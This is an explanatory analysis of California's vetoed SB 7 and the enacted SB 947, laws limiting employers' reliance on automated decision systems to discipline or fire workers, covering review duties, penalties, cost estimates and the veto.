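The Chamber argued that this conflicted with at-will employment, the principle that an employer can generally fire someone at any time without giving a reason. It also said appeals would "grind workplaces to a halt," and that a small restaurant whose owner is its only manager would have to pay an outsider to hear them. The sponsors answered that appeals were needed to prevent confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to ensure the employer had gathered proper evidence.

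The at-will objection described the draft accurately, since an employer that must give reasons and reinstate people can no longer fire at will. But the draft imposed these duties only where the employer had chosen to use an ADS. The restaurant example is a good argument for exempting small employers, but not for removing appeals at a warehouse with 400 workers. The sponsors' reply fits the experimental evidence reasonably well, since a reviewer who sees the flag first may look for reasons to agree with it. The person hearing an appeal would also know about the flag, but would have the worker's account too, which the enrolled bill didn't require anyone to hear.

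The right to correct data was less developed. The Chamber complained that the bill had no procedure for disputed corrections and so would let a worker rewrite every record of clocking in late. The sponsors gave the example of someone who misses a quota because of an emergency and should be able to explain why. That person's data is accurate and lacks only the explanation, so an appeal would have helped more than a correction. By 5 September the legislature had removed both the right to appeal and the right to correct data.

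### Three ways to dismiss a picker

Suppose the warehouse software recommends firing a picker who has averaged 81 items an hour for three weeks against a quota of 90.

In a compliant dismissal, a supervisor reads the score and reviews the scan log, the personnel file and the last two evaluations. She also asks the shift lead whether any equipment failed, although the bill did not clearly require this. Nothing explains the low rate, and the file contains two earlier warnings. She dismisses the picker and gives the picker the post-use notice at the same meeting.

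SB 7 would have prohibited an employer from firing a picker by automatic email after a third week below quota if nobody reviewed the case first. A review after the picker complained would not have changed this, because the employer would already have relied solely on the automated system to make the decision.

A supervisor might receive 40 dismissal flags from the software and click "approve" on each without opening anything else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes case-by-case human control as degrading into this kind of rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. The supervisor would probably have broken the bill's review duty, because personnel files existed and he compiled nothing. He would arguably have relied solely on the software as well. But if he had opened each file for five seconds before approving, the employer could have claimed to meet the letter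 of the bill.

To tell these cases apart, an investigator would want to know which records the reviewer opened, when, and what the reviewer wrote down. An email sent seconds after the flag would be strong evidence of an automatic firing. Approval of all 40 flags would be suspicious but not conclusive, since the software might have been right each time. Approval of flags from a shift when the scanners were down would be stronger evidence. The time spent on a review is a weaker guide, at least once it exceeds a few seconds. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants averaged 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not.

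SB 7 did not require employers to keep any record of the review. The Civil Rights Council's retention rule would require them to keep the scores and underlying data for four years, but there would be a record of the review only if the supervisor wrote one.

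## Enforcement, the 2025 veto and the law signed in 2026

Section 1532 of the California Legislature's enrolled text would have required the Labor Commissioner, the California official who enforces state labor law, to enforce SB 7. The Commissioner could have investigated, ordered temporary relief during a case, issued citations and filed civil suits. The attorney general or a local prosecutor could also have sued. In court, any of them could have asked for a temporary or preliminary injunction, punitive damages and attorney's fees. An injunction might, for example, have stopped a warehouse from using a picking score to fire anyone until the case ended.

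Section 1530 would have barred employers from retaliating against workers, including by firing, demoting or suspending them, for requesting data, complaining to the Labor Commissioner, or cooperating with an investigation. Enforcement would have depended heavily on this protection because outsiders can rarely see how an employer uses its software.

### A $500 penalty and no right to sue

The July draft of SB 7 would have let workers and their unions sue for damages, and it set a civil penalty of $500 "per violation." The September amendments removed the right to sue and the words "per violation." The California Legislature's final floor analysis describes the amended penalty as a flat amount.

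If the warehouse had fired 20 pickers by automatic email, with no human review, it would have owed at least $10,000 under the July wording, and each picker could have sued. Under the enrolled bill it would probably have owed $500 in total, less than a week's pay for one full-time picker. A prosecutor could have argued that each firing was a new violation with its own $500 penalty, but the legislature had just deleted the wording that explicitly treated it that way.

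Damages might have been a stronger deterrent, but the enrolled text was muddled about them. It listed punitive damages as a kind of injunctive relief, which they are not, and referred to an "action for damages" without specifying who could recover them. It is unclear whether a prosecutor could have recovered the 20 pickers' lost wages.

Employees could probably still have sought the penalty through California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), which lets them sue on the state's behalf for civil penalties that state labor officials could collect under the Labor Code. SB 7 would have been part of that code, and nothing in its enrolled text ruled out a PAGA suit, although no court ever had reason to decide the point. A suit would have been worth little to the employee, because the penalty was only $500 and most of the money in a PAGA case goes to the state. Independent contractors can't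 use PAGA at all.

### What the bill would have cost

In August 2025, the Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated the Labor Commissioner's costs at a minimum of $603,000 in the first year and $570,000 a year after that. The office would have needed more money to handle "more than a few dozen" complaints a year, and the committee expected more than that. At 40 complaints a year, $570,000 comes to about $14,000 per complaint, compared with the bill's $500 penalty.

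The committee also expected costs for state agencies as employers. For example, if ten agencies each hired two people, the total would be $3 million a year. These estimates were for the July draft. Dropping appeals would have reduced the agencies' work, but without private suits, more complaints could have gone to the Commissioner.

The Chamber of Commerce commissioned a much larger estimate of the cost to businesses. Encina Advisors' *Economic and Competitiveness Impacts of 2025 Priority Bills* (2025) put it at $524 million to $1.05 billion a year, all of it for extra human resources staff. The low end breaks down as follows:

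| Task | People counted | Share assumed to act | Hours per case | Extra staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals over promotions | 3.4 million | 5% | 6 | 508 | $123 million |
| Appeals over bonuses | 2.4 million | 5% | 6 | 358 | $87 million |
| Data requests and corrections | 10.7 million | 2% | 12 | 1,290 | $313 million |

The high end simply doubles the hours.

This estimate is not much use for judging the enrolled bill. Appeals make up about 40 percent of the total. The legislature removed appeals over promotions and bonuses on 9 July, six weeks after Encina finished its work, and removed the remaining appeals in September. The other 60 percent comes from a right to see and correct any data an ADS used. The enrolled bill had no right to correct data and gave access only to data used in discipline, termination and deactivation decisions.

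The estimate was also weak even for the draft it described. Encina treated every employee of a business with at least 50 employees as subject to an ADS. It estimated possible appeals over promotions from a survey of how many people had received a promotion in the past year, though these people seem the least likely to appeal. It gave no evidence for the 5 percent and 2 percent rates. It priced all the work at the average pay of a human resources manager, $186,896 plus benefits.

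Encina's cost estimate would have been higher if it had included businesses with fewer than 50 employees and the cost of writing notices and reviewing dismissals. Its assumption of 12 hours per data request has some support, since that comes to about $1,460, close to the average of $1,524 that it cites from the research firm Gartner. But Gartner's figure is for general privacy requests, which can cover far more than the data behind one dismissal.

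For a rough sense of the difference, if employers relied primarily on software to discipline or fire 100,000 people a year, and a fifth of those people asked for their data, the cost would be about $29 million at Encina's 12 hours and staff costs. The 100,000 and the one-fifth are invented, and nobody seems to know the real figures.

### Newsom's three reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom shared McNerney's concern that unregulated use of automated decision systems can harm workers, but gave three reasons for refusing to sign SB 7. He did not mention cost, although he cited it in several other vetoes that fall. The California Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2025) reprints the message.

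Newsom first objected to the notices, which he said would burden businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" without directly addressing misuse. He had a point about breadth, since the warehouse would have had to give notice of software that proposed Saturday shifts. But the notice requirement applied only to decisions with a material effect on workers. It's also hard to see how the bill as a whole failed to address misuse, since it banned firing people based on software output alone, as Newsom acknowledged in his own summary of the bill, and banned using software to punish workers for exercising their rights.

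Newsom's second objection was to broad restrictions on how employers could use the software. He said the customer-ratings rule, for example, would take away a tool for rewarding high performers. This was largely accurate, because the rule covered pay and promotion as well as discipline, so a hotel could not have used software that awarded bonuses mainly on guest ratings. But he overstated the rule by saying it banned the practice "altogether". Ratings could still have been a secondary input, and a manager could have read them and awarded the bonus without an ADS. Limiting the rule to discipline and deactivation would have met his objection.

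Finally, Newsom wanted to see how well the privacy agency's forthcoming rules worked before adding a new law. He correctly said that those rules "partially" covered discipline and firing, because they don't cover public employers or most small businesses, and they don't apply where a qualified person properly reviews the output. Waiting for evidence was reasonable, but he signed SB 947 three months before businesses had to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

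The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom for the veto and said business leaders were ready to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach" (CalChamber, 2025), but it then opposed SB 947.

### How SB 947 got narrower

McNerney's second bill, SB 947, started out broad. An early version would have let workers sue, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 No Robo Bosses Act*, a law firm's summary. The June 2026 draft dropped that right but still covered independent contractors, required an independent investigation before a dismissal based primarily on an automated decision system, and banned employment decisions based on predictions of a worker's behavior. The California Legislature's committee analysis of that draft presents SB 947 as a response to the veto. It quotes Newsom's first two objections but omits the one about the privacy agency.

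By the end of August, the legislature had removed all of those provisions. The Assembly passed the bill 53–14 on 30 August, and the Senate gave final approval 28–10 the next day. The version that became law keeps SB 7's definition of an ADS but imposes far fewer duties.

| | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | Workers and job applicants | None |
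| Customer ratings as main input | Banned | Allowed |
| Discipline or firing on ADS output alone | Banned | Banned |
| Discipline or firing based mainly on ADS output | A human reviews the output and any other relevant information | A human must corroborate the decision |
| Output that nobody can corroborate | No rule | Employer may not use it for the decision |
| Worker's access to data | A copy of 12 months of data, once every 12 months | A description of the data |
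| Burden of proof | No rule | On the employer, once someone shows it used an ADS |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce | May enforce |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |

From 1 July 2027, the warehouse can introduce its picking software without telling anyone. Its pickers should still learn their quotas, because a separate state law, which SB 947 does not change, requires employers to describe quotas in writing when they hire someone. The Saturday scheduling program will be subject only to SB 947's general bans, such as the one on inferring protected status. SB 947 does not protect a driver who is correctly classified as an independent contractor and loses access to an app, though a misclassified driver could claim to be an employee.

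One of the general bans is also weaker in SB 947. SB 7 would have prohibited using an ADS to "identify, profile, predict, or take adverse action against" a worker for exercising legal rights, while SB 947 prohibits using one to "predict and take adverse action." The word "and" suggests that an employer breaks the ban only by doing both. A company that used software to predict which workers would join a union, and then did nothing to them, would probably have violated SB 7 but may not violate SB 947. The SB 947 provision does cover a wide range of rights, and *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) calls it broadly worded.

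Two other changes widened the law. SB 947 explicitly includes the California State University, community colleges and charter cities, and covers the University of California if its regents agree. The bill also limits the exemption for federal work to systems needed to comply with federal requirements on aircraft development, national security, defense or space.

### What it means to corroborate a score

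If the warehouse relies primarily on the picking score to fire someone, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer may use "data that was collected or used to produce the ADS output" or other supporting information, such as evaluations, personnel files or witness interviews.

*Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a guide from the employment law firm CDF Labor Law, tells employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and interviews. That is sensible advice, but the law joins these items with "or", which makes each one optional. As under SB 7, a reviewer could check the score only against the scan log, which would not reveal a broken scanner.

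SB 947 is stronger than SB 7 when the reviewer finds a problem. If the reviewer finds the output "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", or the employer can't corroborate it, the employer may not use it to discipline or fire the worker. SB 7 would have let a manager fire a picker over a score even after the reviewer blamed it on a jammed conveyor, which SB 947 prohibits. The manager could still fire the picker for something else, such as repeated lateness. The reviewer also doesn't have to be independent, so a supervisor who wants someone gone could corroborate the score themselves.

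The worker gets a written notice at the time of the decision. It must disclose that the employer primarily relied on an ADS, whereas SB 7's notice only had to disclose that an ADS had assisted. It must also tell the worker that a human corroborated the output, whom to contact, and that the worker can get "a meaningful, objective description" of their own data.

Workers can find mistakes more easily in a copy of their data than in a description of it. A picker who is told only that "your scans averaged 81 items an hour over three weeks" can't tell that the scanner stopped recording one afternoon. However, SB 947 dropped the limit of one request every 12 months, so a picker who asked after a warning in March could ask again after being fired in October. Neither bill set a deadline for the employer to answer.

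### The burden of proof and a leftover word

Like SB 7, SB 947 leaves "primarily" undefined, but it shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the Labor Commissioner or a prosecutor shows that the employer used an ADS in the decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice.

This may prove to be SB 947's most important improvement. Like SB 7, SB 947 doesn't require employers to keep a record of the review, but an employer without one will struggle to prove that a review took place. The supervisor who approved 40 flags without opening a file, for example, would have very little to show an investigator. That is presumably why CDF Labor Law advises clients to document each review.

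The clause has a drafting mistake, though. It shifts the burden once an ADS "was used to make a disciplinary or deactivation decision" but does not mention termination, so an employer that fired someone could argue that the burden never shifted. The word "deactivation" appears nowhere else in the operative text and looks like a leftover from drafts that covered contractors.

That argument will probably fail. The same sentence requires proof that the employer complied "when making the disciplinary or termination decision", which makes little sense if firings never trigger the requirement. Firing someone for missing a quota is also arguably disciplinary. A layoff would be a harder case, because it ends a job without disciplining anyone.

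If the warehouse fires 20 pickers by automatic email after July 2027, the penalty will be at least $10,000. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, 2026) notes that the law gives workers no private right of action. It's still unclear whether they can sue under PAGA, since workers bring PAGA suits on the state's behalf and SB 947 doesn't mention PAGA. The question now matters more because the penalty grows with each violation. CDF Labor Law also lists reinstatement among the Commissioner's remedies, but SB 947 doesn't name it, so the power would presumably have to come from the general Labor Code procedures that the law refers to.

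### The signing and the arguments over it

Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026, along with three other bills on AI at work, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). One of them, AB 1883, restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems. Earlier drafts of SB 7 would have banned using an ADS to infer emotional states, so part of what McNerney gave up in 2025 became law through another bill. Of the remaining two, one requires employers to disclose AI's role in certain mass layoffs, and the other generally prohibits surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

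The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory and called the bills the strongest AI guardrails in the country. Tobey and colleagues support the claim that SB 947's main rule is the first of its kind, writing that no other US state bans employers from relying solely on an ADS to discipline or fire workers.

In the committee analysis, supporters cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a résumé-writing website, to show that the ban was needed. In the survey, 60 percent of managers used AI for important decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it make final decisions with no human input, which would be about 12 percent of all managers. The survey also covered raises and layoffs, so the share who let software alone decide whom to discipline or fire could be lower.

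The Chamber's coalition's main complaints were that the June draft regulated low-risk uses, undid amendments that had narrowed SB 7, exposed even the smallest employers to costly litigation, and would discourage tools that could reduce bias. The final amendments addressed much of this. They removed the ban on behavioral predictions, and most of the remaining duties apply only to discipline and firing, which are not low-risk uses. The coalition was right that SB 947 has no exemption for small employers. A restaurant whose owner is its only manager has to comply, but the owner can do the corroborating and has no extra duties if the software played only a minor part.

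The concern about bias is harder to assess. A consistent score might well be fairer than a supervisor who has favorites, and some employers may stop using scores to avoid the paperwork. But SB 947 lets employers keep using them as long as a person can confirm the result.

As of early December 2026, there appear to be no lawsuits against SB 947, official guidance on it or amendments to it. The legislature has until 1 July 2027 to replace "deactivation" with "termination" before the burden-of-proof clause takes effect.
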